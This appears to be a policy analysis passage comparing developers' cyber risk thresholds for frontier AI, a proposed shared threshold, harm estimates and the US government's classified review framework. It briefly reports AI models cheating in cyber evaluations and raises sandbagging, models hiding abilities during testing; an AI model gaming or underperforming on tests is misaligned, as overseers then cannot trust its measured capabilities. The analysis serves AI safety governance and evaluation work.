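- **Network attack:** the model completes at least one difficult simulated attack on a corporate network, within ten attempts, without setting off the standard defences.
- **Zero-day exploitation:** an agent demonstrably exploits a critical flaw in popular real software.

AISI's range The Last Ones would not provide the first kind of evidence, because it has no defences to set off.

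Meta introduces these examples as evidence of "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is a much lower standard. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and so being rated High under the example, though it probably wouldn't be rated High under the general description.

Meta also defines the token budget loosely. It promises a generous budget, up to the model's maximum context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) or the point where performance stops improving. These limits can be very far apart. A one-million-token context would be less than half of AISI's low budget for separate tasks, while Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

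Short tasks can't show whether a model has reached Meta's zero-day outcome, because the scenario for that outcome covers flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Even a real discovery may not be enough. Once a model has found a flaw, nobody can observe how long people would have needed to find it, so Meta would have to rely on experts' estimates. Irregular's experts were poor at predicting which real targets would be difficult for its models. That is a reason for caution about such estimates, although predicting what is difficult for a model is different from estimating how long people would need.

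### Help for a particular attacker

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, specifies the attacker most clearly. A model crosses the framework's cyber threshold if it gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. The person must be able to use the model to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. A tool that only finds flaws would stay below the threshold, which leaves more room for defensive tools.

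The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which one group works with the model and another works without it. Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. Amazon doesn't define "material", so readers could disagree about whether this result is material or inconclusive.

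Amazon's wording makes such a study especially hard to run. People with an undergraduate's knowledge would rarely find a new, high-value flaw in a few days, with or without help, so most studies would have to use planted flaws. Participants would then be doing short tasks, and someone would have to judge whether success on those tasks carries over to undiscovered flaws.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied the threshold to Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon used tests of security knowledge and the capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. Experts then tested the model in realistic practice networks, first on its own, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. Amazon concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

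There was less evidence for cyber than for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon commissioned an independent uplift study with nearly 800 participants for these weapons, but Krishna and colleagues describe no comparable study for cyber. They name outside reviewers for weapons and AI research, but none for cyber. In one place they also describe the attacker as a "non-expert", which could mean a complete beginner. A beginner needs more help than an undergraduate, so a model could cross the threshold for one and not for the other.

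Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2026, grades models on four levels (it is a different document from OpenAI's framework of the same name):

| Level | What the model does | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information, but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Normal rules |
| Medium | Helps a low-skilled person with simple deception by partly automating separate tasks, but not carrying them out | Normal rules |
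| High | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful help to find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts use novel strategies against hardened targets | Further review and safeguards |

For release decisions, Microsoft's four levels work like a single threshold between Medium and High. The difference between High and Critical mainly affects how well Microsoft protects the model from theft.

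A model might also reach Critical without reaching High, by helping a beginner exploit a major flaw but not helping anybody carry out a highly disruptive attack. Short tasks could supply some evidence for that part of Critical. RAND's results for novices with AI agents are evidence of this kind, though they come from capture-the-flag exercises, not from major flaws in real software.

Microsoft's Medium level for cyber covers help with separate tasks, but only if the model doesn't carry them out itself. A model that completes short offensive tasks itself, without making highly disruptive attacks any easier, fits neither Medium nor High. A short-horizon threshold would fill this gap. Microsoft could have defined its cyber levels by task length, as it already does for general autonomy, where the levels run from tasks of less than an hour, through a few hours, to several days.

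Microsoft first screens models with general benchmarks, in subjects such as reasoning and software engineering, and examines a model more closely if it does well. This first screen doesn't include short cyber tasks either, though Microsoft wants to move towards testing dangerous skills directly. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which would now exclude Cybench. This rule is useful because it retires a test before it saturates.

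Amazon and Microsoft both measure uplift against what is currently available. Amazon uses public research and tools, and Microsoft includes open-weight models. This baseline rises as the available tools and models improve. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber skills, so an unchanged model could provide material uplift in January and almost none by August, even though the total danger would have grown. Meta and Google avoid this problem by comparing with a world that has no frontier AI.

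### What a number settles

Magic, the coding-model company, uses numbers in its threshold, while these four companies use words such as "material". Magic's threshold refers to a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding zero-days, and to an attacker with an undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing.

The word "tenfold" specifies how much uplift is enough. If two testers agree that the cost of finding a flaw has fallen from $50,000 to $6,000, they must also agree that the model is below the threshold, because the fall is only about eightfold. Under Amazon's term, "material", they could still disagree about whether the uplift was enough.

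The $1 million limit on the attacker's resources implies a rough token budget. AISI's attempts on separate tasks cost about $10 each, and at that rate $1 million buys 100,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail almost any normal test, including one that allows ten attempts, but an attacker with this budget could expect about ten successes. The three-month limit restricts how long the attacker has to check the results.

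Several questions remain open:

- **Which flaws count?** A zero-day in an obscure program may be easy to find and worth little to an attacker.
- **What is the starting cost?** A tenfold fall from the cost in 2023 is easier to reach than a tenfold fall from last year's.
- **What does the cost include?** Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, of which 10 are genuine, and an expert charges $100 to check each one. Checking alone then costs $10,000 per genuine flaw, however cheap the tokens are.
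- **How much cheaper is the whole attack?** In the 70-day example, finding the flaw ten times faster made the whole attack only about four times faster.

A company also needs to justify the number it chooses. A tenfold fall in cost is easier to check than a "material" one, but a fivefold fall might already be dangerous. To justify a tenfold threshold, the company would first have to decide how much risk it will accept, then work out how large a fall in cost would exceed that level.

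Companies rarely define how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

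These grades measure companies' written commitments, not how well they managed risk, and they involve subjective judgement. They also predate the 2026 versions of Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a median of 18% suggests that vague cyber thresholds are part of a wider problem.

### How much the developers agree

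The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds were converging on two dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as an important marker.

The developers seem to agree about which dangers matter, but their current thresholds differ more than this suggests. Google mentions neither beginners nor autonomous attacks in its level. Amazon's threshold involves an attacker who already has some training, and it requires automated exploitation of flaws rather than a complete automated attack. Microsoft's cyber levels cover beginners but not fully autonomous attacks. Meta's new version no longer requires the first outcome to be automated, although autonomous attacks remain among its tests.

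The Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift and security "best practice" have no agreed meanings, and would like the industry to settle both. The gap affects both halves of the consensus, because nobody can decide when help for a beginner is enough or which targets an autonomous attack has to defeat.

It also found that frameworks generally don't cover what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers could do with AI, although these attackers may be able to cause the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to many people. A model that makes 10,000 beginners slightly more effective might do more damage than one that makes a single group far more effective, but a study of individual uplift would detect only the second effect.

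No single test is likely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum suggests looking at five abilities together: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. It is not yet clear which combination of evidence would be enough. Short tasks can test parts of the first four abilities, but testing the fifth requires a whole operation.

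### Should developers write the shared standard?

The best argument for letting developers write the thresholds is that they have the evidence. They can test models months before anyone else and have the resources to run thousands of attempts. They also see how people misuse their products, and few outsiders could have assembled the 12,000 cases behind Google's method.

Much of the material for a better standard already exists. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For cyber, a drafter could combine Google's fixed baseline, Meta's provisional High rating, Amazon's description of the attacker and Microsoft's rule on saturated tests. IT Brief Australia reported in September 2026 that Microsoft considers the lack of consistent measurement a major gap, because nobody can properly assess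 progress if each organisation measures differently.

The main argument against letting developers set the thresholds is that they would be limiting their own products. A lower threshold means earlier safeguards, later releases and lost sales, so the developers, who have the best evidence, would also have the most to gain from a high one. Their existing frameworks give some grounds for concern. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the changes but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

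A shared standard could also spread the weaknesses of individual frameworks. Several companies already judge their risks relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. If the shared standard allowed this, one poorly protected model could justify weaker safeguards at every company. A standard that every company must approve is also likely to leave the most contested terms undefined, as the Forum's consensus has done so far.

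Excluding developers would probably make the standard worse, because an outside author would face the same measurement problems with less information. It seems better for developers to contribute tasks, cost data and records of misuse, while someone with no model to release chooses the threshold and checks the results. Meta's framework, for example, doesn't explain why the cut-off for its screen is 75%. This does little harm while the figure affects only Meta, but in a shared standard, a company whose next model was likely to score 78% would have a strong reason to argue for 80%.

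## A proposed common minimum threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a cyber threshold that all developers would share. They list affiliations with Brown University and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, so the proposal comes from outside the industry. Developers would measure their models in the same way and act at the same minimum level, though any could choose a stricter one. Their current thresholds differ too much to compare, so a company can release a model under weak rules while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors. Those competitors then have a reason to weaken their own rules.

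### The lowest trigger

The proposal has three levels. The lowest uses The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A developer must add "enhanced safeguards" once its model completes all 32 steps of the attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. The evaluator must fix the harness and the number of attempts beforehand, so nobody can stop early or change the set-up after seeing the results.

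Anterola and colleagues chose the first completion of the range as the threshold because they think it marks an abrupt change in capability. No model from before 2026 had finished the range. The average number of steps completed suggests more gradual progress. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) averaged 11 steps, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 16, and Mythos Preview (April 2026) averaged 22. Models were probably improving steadily until some began to finish the range. The threshold is still useful because an attacker may gain little from an attack that stalls halfway.

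OpenAI had been treating models as High since February, two months before any model finished the range, so the common minimum would have taken effect later than OpenAI's existing rule. That is acceptable for a minimum, which matters most for companies with weaker rules or none. The paper's example is April 2026, when OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5 but Anthropic's RSP required none for Mythos Preview, which did better on the range. The proposal would have covered both models. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back anyway, so a common minimum would have made that decision mandatory without necessarily changing the outcome.

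The proposal doesn't define "enhanced safeguards" or specify a harness or number of attempts. AISI's harness would be the natural choice. McFadyen and colleagues describe it as a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, has a common set of security tools, and condenses its earlier work when a run exceeds the model's context window.

### One completion is enough

Anterola and colleagues don't want a developer's duties to depend on "a single noisy draw", meaning one lucky run. Their trigger therefore applies only if the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval is above zero. This interval is the range of true completion rates that are reasonably compatible with the test result.

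This protection doesn't work. A model with a true completion rate of zero can never finish the range, so a single completion already proves that the rate is above zero. With one completion in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.0025% for a thousand, but it never reaches zero, so the rule with the interval is the same as the rule without it.

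| Completions in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Lower end above 0? | Lower end above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |

To guard against a lucky run, the rule would have to require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above some positive figure. If that figure were 5%, a model would need three completions in ten. But the 5% would then have to be justified, and the yes-or-no line was chosen to avoid that.

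A single completion may still be a sensible trigger, because an attacker could also succeed by luck. A faulty test is a bigger concern than a lucky run. AISI has found models cheating in its cyber evaluations, and a model may also benefit from a mistake in the network setup. Reading the full record of the successful run would protect against such errors better than any confidence interval.

The rule is weaker in the other direction. The exact upper limit on a model's true completion rate is 31% if it fails all ten attempts and 22% if it fails all fifteen. The paper's results table doesn't account for these limits and puts the success rate below 5% for three models that never finished in 10 or 15 attempts.

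The number of attempts therefore acts as a hidden threshold. Under the formula behind Meta's pass@10 score, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 23% of tests with five attempts, 40% of tests with ten, and 95% of tests with 59. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose a small number if it could set its own in advance. A common minimum needs the same number for every company. That number could be fairly large, since AISI paid about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.6, and 59 attempts at that price would cost about $5,000.

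### Tests for the higher steps

Anterola and colleagues place two steps above the lowest trigger, first the autonomous discovery of flaws and then autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. They separate the two because AI systems already find real flaws in large numbers. TitanCA, a system of coordinated AI agents, found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, but that doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected network. Anterola and colleagues set no pass mark for either step, so a regulator could only apply the lowest trigger today.

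The criteria for choosing tests were that they be hard for current models, replicated by independent groups, and directly relevant to real risk. Cybench does not qualify because it is saturated and tests skills only separately.

The proposal excludes saturated tests, but not all short tasks. It keeps BountyBench as a supporting test because models solved at most 5 of its 47 tasks on the first try. It also considers CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about real, published flaws, for the discovery step. Its evidence that CyberGym is still hard is a top score of about 20% from a 2025 study. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of CyberGym with OpenAI's own harness. The proposal disregards that score because outsiders can't check it, but the score suggests that the full set may already be much easier than 20% implies.

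The Last Ones doesn't fully meet the criteria either. No independent group has replicated AISI's results, and the range may now be too easy for the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, which has stronger security controls and no planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

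Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This record suggests a true success rate of at least 74%. However, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weaker evidence about well-defended companies than the perfect score suggests.

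Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, from two models that OpenAI rated Critical. A similar range could test the proposal's top step, especially if it had active defenders. But it might not stay useful for long, since only about eight months passed between AISI's report of the first completion of The Last Ones and its report on Zero Energy. A common minimum tied to one named range would need regular replacement.

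### How much harm a model might add

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm that wide access to a model would cause. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They add up the results for ten types of attack, from simple phishing to the compromise of national systems.

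The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure used as a lower bound.

Ransomware attacks on large companies show how the method works. The example assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which gives $100 billion of harm a year. It also assumes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000 a year, and that 60% of these would succeed, because the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

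| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, common malware, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale compromise | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
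| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The authors say that all the detailed inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the figures for each type of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a network with no defenders, where the model starts with a foothold. When the authors multiply the chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4% for the same quantity. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

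Another assumption lowers the total. The model applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so criminals who are already active gain nothing from AI. If their success rates rose by the same amount in the table's first two rows, the added harm would increase by another $96.5 billion. That seems at least as plausible as the model's assumption, since existing criminals have the experience to use a new tool.

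The authors also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. To test how much this matters, they remove 75% of the added harm from the first row, where they think AI defences are most mature, and the total falls to $30.7 billion. Removing all of that row's added harm still leaves about $18 billion.

The estimate gives little support to the trigger itself. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never finishes the range would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, and one that finishes in 2 of 10 attempts would add $55.9 billion, so estimated harm does not rise sharply at the first completion. They accept that the trigger has to be justified without the dollar figures, and say that it is.

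If the table is even roughly right, it strengthens the case for a threshold on short tasks. In the table, almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from cheap attacks in large numbers, and writing a convincing email or adapting common malware is much closer to a short task than to a 32-step intrusion. The paper warns, however, that the large share for such attacks is a modelling choice and not a finding.

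### From added harm to limits on access

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues measure this as exposure, with ordinary public access set at 100%. To keep the added harm below a chosen limit, exposure must be no higher than

maximum exposure = acceptable harm / harm under public access

For a limit of $1 billion a year, the target is $1 billion divided by the $67.9 billion of added yearly harm under public access, or about 1.5%. The target would be about 7% if the baseline were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

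| Access | Assumed exposure | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60%, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Verified users only | 0.1% to 9%, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Close to 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

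Only the last two kinds of access stay below $1 billion. The result for verified users is fragile because no measurements support the exposure figures. The figures are based on the assumption that identity checks stop nearly all low-skilled criminals but few state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. If the figures were a little over three times too low, access for verified users would also exceed the $1 billion limit.

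The useful part is the list of things an auditor would have to measure. The authors break exposure down as

exposure = access × capability × throughput × missed detection + leakage

Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers get an account, safeguards leave them with half of the model's dangerous ability, usage limits halve what they can do with it, and monitoring misses half of the misuse. Multiplying these gives 1.25%, which leaves at most 0.25 percentage points for leakage, such as theft of the model. The numbers are invented to illustrate how several moderate barriers can together meet a strict target. The calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. An attacker who is good at faking an identity is probably also good at avoiding detection, in which case the true exposure would be higher.

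Another problem is that the $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which counts the damage from a single incident, while the paper compares it with harm from all attacks over a year. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses the figure only as an order of magnitude, but the result depends on which measure is used. The model is 68 times over the limit when measured by yearly total. It adds almost nothing when measured by single incidents, because only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average harm above $1 billion per success. The paper's inputs imply that public access would add about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years.

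Neither answer is very reliable, because the same inputs imply about seven such successes a year without any AI. That looks far too high given how rare attacks on that scale have been.

### Networks of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs and would instead estimate risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states. Arrows show which quantities affect which others, and each node has a table of how likely each of its states is, given the states of the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

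Their example is phishing, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. A simplified version needs only two other nodes, the quality of the email and the company's filter. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on the links in emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that 10% of phishing emails get past the filter, and that one in five is as good as the AI's. The chance that an email leads to a click is then

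0.1 × (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 54%) = 2.0%

If AI raises the share of good emails to nine in ten, the chance rises to 5.0%. If the company then improves its filter so that only 4% of emails get through, the chance falls back to 2.0%. A test of the AI model alone would show only the rise. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Before either change, an email that led to a click had a 53% chance of being a good one, although only a fifth of all emails were good.

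A Bayesian network could fix some weaknesses in the expected-harm model. Anterola and colleagues treat types of attack as separate, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, and use single figures where they have only rough guesses. The network can represent both the connections between attacks and the uncertainty in the figures. It can also combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and show which of these affects the result most.

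The drawback is that this approach takes a lot of work and data. Jackson and colleagues have built only small demonstration networks and give no estimate for any real model. Experts disagree about many of the probabilities, and security companies' reports may exaggerate threats that their products address. Somebody would also have to keep revising the network's structure as attacks change. Evaluators could test the network by giving it the information available before a known campaign, such as the Chinese espionage operation of 2025, and checking whether it predicts something similar. A few such tests would not be enough to show that its probabilities are accurate.

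The network does not remove the need for a cut-off either. If it puts the chance of intolerable risk at 12%, someone must still decide whether that is too high for the developer to release the model. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a question for society, not statisticians. Their method would let a regulator adjust safeguards gradually as the probability rises, but a decision on release would still need a cut-off.

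### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

Under the common minimum, a developer has no extra duties until a test shows that its model can complete the attack. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make an "inability argument", which is that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards.

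The argument starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists ways in which the AI could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The template's example is a person with technical skills but little security knowledge who attacks critical national infrastructure.
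2. **Proxy tasks.** For each risk, the developer chooses exercises that need similar skills. In the example, these are capture-the-flag tasks on finding and exploiting flaws.
3. **Pass marks.** People at different skill levels do the tasks with only a web search to help them. The claim is that the AI doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a security apprentice.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model alone or with human users, and shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

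The developer needs to examine only the easiest ways of causing serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Short tasks suit this kind of argument for the same reason they make a good first screen.

Goemans and colleagues also require the developer to list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. Evaluators might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. A government might have better training data than the testers and get better performance from the model. Attackers might invent a kind of attack that nobody thought to test, so the developer must watch for new attacks after release and have a plan for taking the model offline. The developer might not follow that plan, because a company loses money when it withdraws a product.

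The possibility that a model hides its abilities on purpose has become a more serious defeater since 2024, when the authors thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do so. OpenAI's sandbagging test of Astra makes a low score harder to rely on.

The template deliberately sets no numerical risk limit. Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody can yet measure such a limit reliably, and that connecting test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. The expected-harm model supports this, because its 1.5% target depends on inputs that could be wrong by a factor of ten. But "no unacceptable risk" gives a regulator little to check, as do "material" and "significant" in the developers' frameworks.

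The template also treats each claim as either true or false, which can hide how doubts accumulate. If an argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The paper suggests adding probabilities in future work, which would make the safety case more like a Bayesian network.

Developers of the most capable models can no longer make the inability argument in good faith, because their models solve nearly all the short tasks it relies on. They have to argue instead that their safeguards prevent harm. The inability argument is still useful for smaller models, and a developer could combine it with the common minimum. If a model failed every attempt at the range, the developer would have to explain why the failures reflect a lack of ability rather than too few attempts or a poor harness.

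### The model or the harness

All these methods measure what a particular model can do. Riegler and colleagues object that capability is a property of the model, the harness and the test together, so a limit on the model alone can miss much of the danger. Their own evidence is the tiny model that found every planted flaw inside a purpose-built pipeline but hardly any without it. They also cite a project that automatically searched for better harnesses and, using an open-weight model, found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, two of them critical.

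This objection applies to the common minimum. Evaluators need a fixed harness to compare companies fairly, but attackers can use any harness. A model that fails every attempt with the official harness might succeed with a better one published a month later. TitanCA poses the same problem for the higher steps, because its 203 discoveries came from a system of agents rather than one model working alone.

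Riegler and colleagues want whoever builds and controls a harness to assess what the whole system can do. EU law doesn't clearly cover that person. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses none. Riegler and colleagues don't expect criminals to assess their own tools, so the duty to assess would fall on testers, companies and public buyers who produce or rely on capability figures.

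A better model can make a large difference even when nobody improves the harness. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the average number of steps doubled between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview with a simple standard agent. The evidence doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models. Riegler and colleagues don't claim that they do, and tested only one small model on one small program, for which they had repeatedly adjusted the pipeline.

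A good reply to the objection is that restricting a model still gives defenders more time. Riegler and colleagues accept this, and add that limiting access is a reasonable precaution because a developer can't know what others will get out of a model. However, they dispute how much time defenders gain. Holding back one model may delay particular attacks on particular products, but a competitor's model with similar skills arrived within weeks of Mythos Preview.

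Another reply is that most attackers couldn't build a good harness. Riegler and colleagues answer that policy is mainly aimed at governments and organised criminals, who have the necessary skills, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody has published it. But under the expected-harm model, the typical attacker matters a great deal if most of the added harm comes from large numbers of low-skilled criminals. Restricting a model could then prevent much of that harm until an open-weight model and a ready-made harness can do the same work. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind, the value of a restriction depends largely on how many flaws defenders can find and patch in that time.

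## The classified US threshold

The US government's cyber threshold is classified, so very few outsiders can check it for mistakes, whereas anyone can check the trigger that Anterola and colleagues published. In Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to set the threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access before release.

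### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text, gave three departments 60 days to build classified cyber tests, set the threshold and design a voluntary review process with developers. It divides the work like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified tests | The Treasury; the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cyber agency, CISA |
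| Advise them | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST, the standards agency |
| Set the threshold | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | "The Federal Government", with no agency named |
| Choose the trusted partners who get a model early | Developers and the government together |

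The NSA is the US agency for electronic intelligence, so its staff should know what a skilled attacker can do. NIST has only an advisory role, although it was already testing models. In May, it had announced voluntary agreements covering tests in classified settings (NIST, 2026). Developers often give NIST's AI centre, CAISI, versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none.

The order leaves some doubt about who decides whether a particular model is covered. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the paragraph covers both assessing models and setting the threshold. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes this to mean that the director does both. On a narrower reading, the director only sets the threshold, and another official could apply it.

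The government can have access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "other trusted partners", who are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure. The public gets the model after the partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it first. A model could therefore reach the public well over 30 days after the government first gets it.

Section 3 also rules out using it to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought officials were running a licensing system in practice would have to sue under some other law.

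The public text covers only two of the seven items a complete threshold has to settle, and both loosely. It gives the task as "advanced cyber capabilities" and the consequence as an invitation to share the model. The length of the tasks, the targets, the human help, the token budget and the success rate are either classified or not specified at all. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA tests short tasks, whole attacks or both, which makes a large difference to how many models are covered. Leading models now solve nearly all of the usual short exercises, so a threshold based on those would cover most new models from the leading developers, while one based on attacks against hardened networks might cover very few.

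### What officials told the companies

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The official's statement was about the review process and didn't confirm that the NSA had set the threshold, which was also due on 1 August.

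Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those who reviewed it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also took part. Companies that officials didn't invite learned nothing. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they have to follow it largely from memory.

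Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

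This definition doesn't fit easily with the order, which calls for a threshold of cyber ability. Whether a model reaches such a threshold doesn't depend on what its competitors can do. But if "state of the art" means matching the best current models, a model with the same hacking skill could be covered this year and exempt next year, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. Officials may intend a model to meet both tests, but the published material doesn't make this clear.

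The framework also leaves out open models. Axios reports that it explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, though the order itself makes no such exception. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a skill that triggers a review in January could be available in an unreviewed open model by August. Developers also can't recall an open model once people have copied it, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw a closed model in June.

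The exception has some merit on competitive grounds. A voluntary American process is unlikely to reach Chinese developers, and delaying only American open models by weeks might send users to Chinese ones. But if the threshold measures how dangerous a model is, the government should at least use it to identify which open models have crossed it, even when nobody can do much about them.

The preference for nearly finished models also has a drawback, because a review that starts a few weeks before release would come too late to prevent an incident during testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. But a finished model is easier to assess, since later training won't make the results out of date.

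### What has come out since

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the first result, 132 pages of records that were almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

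The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November. By early December, the framework had apparently been neither officially released nor leaked in full. Semafor had reported in August that officials were telling AI companies about plans for a public event to promote it.

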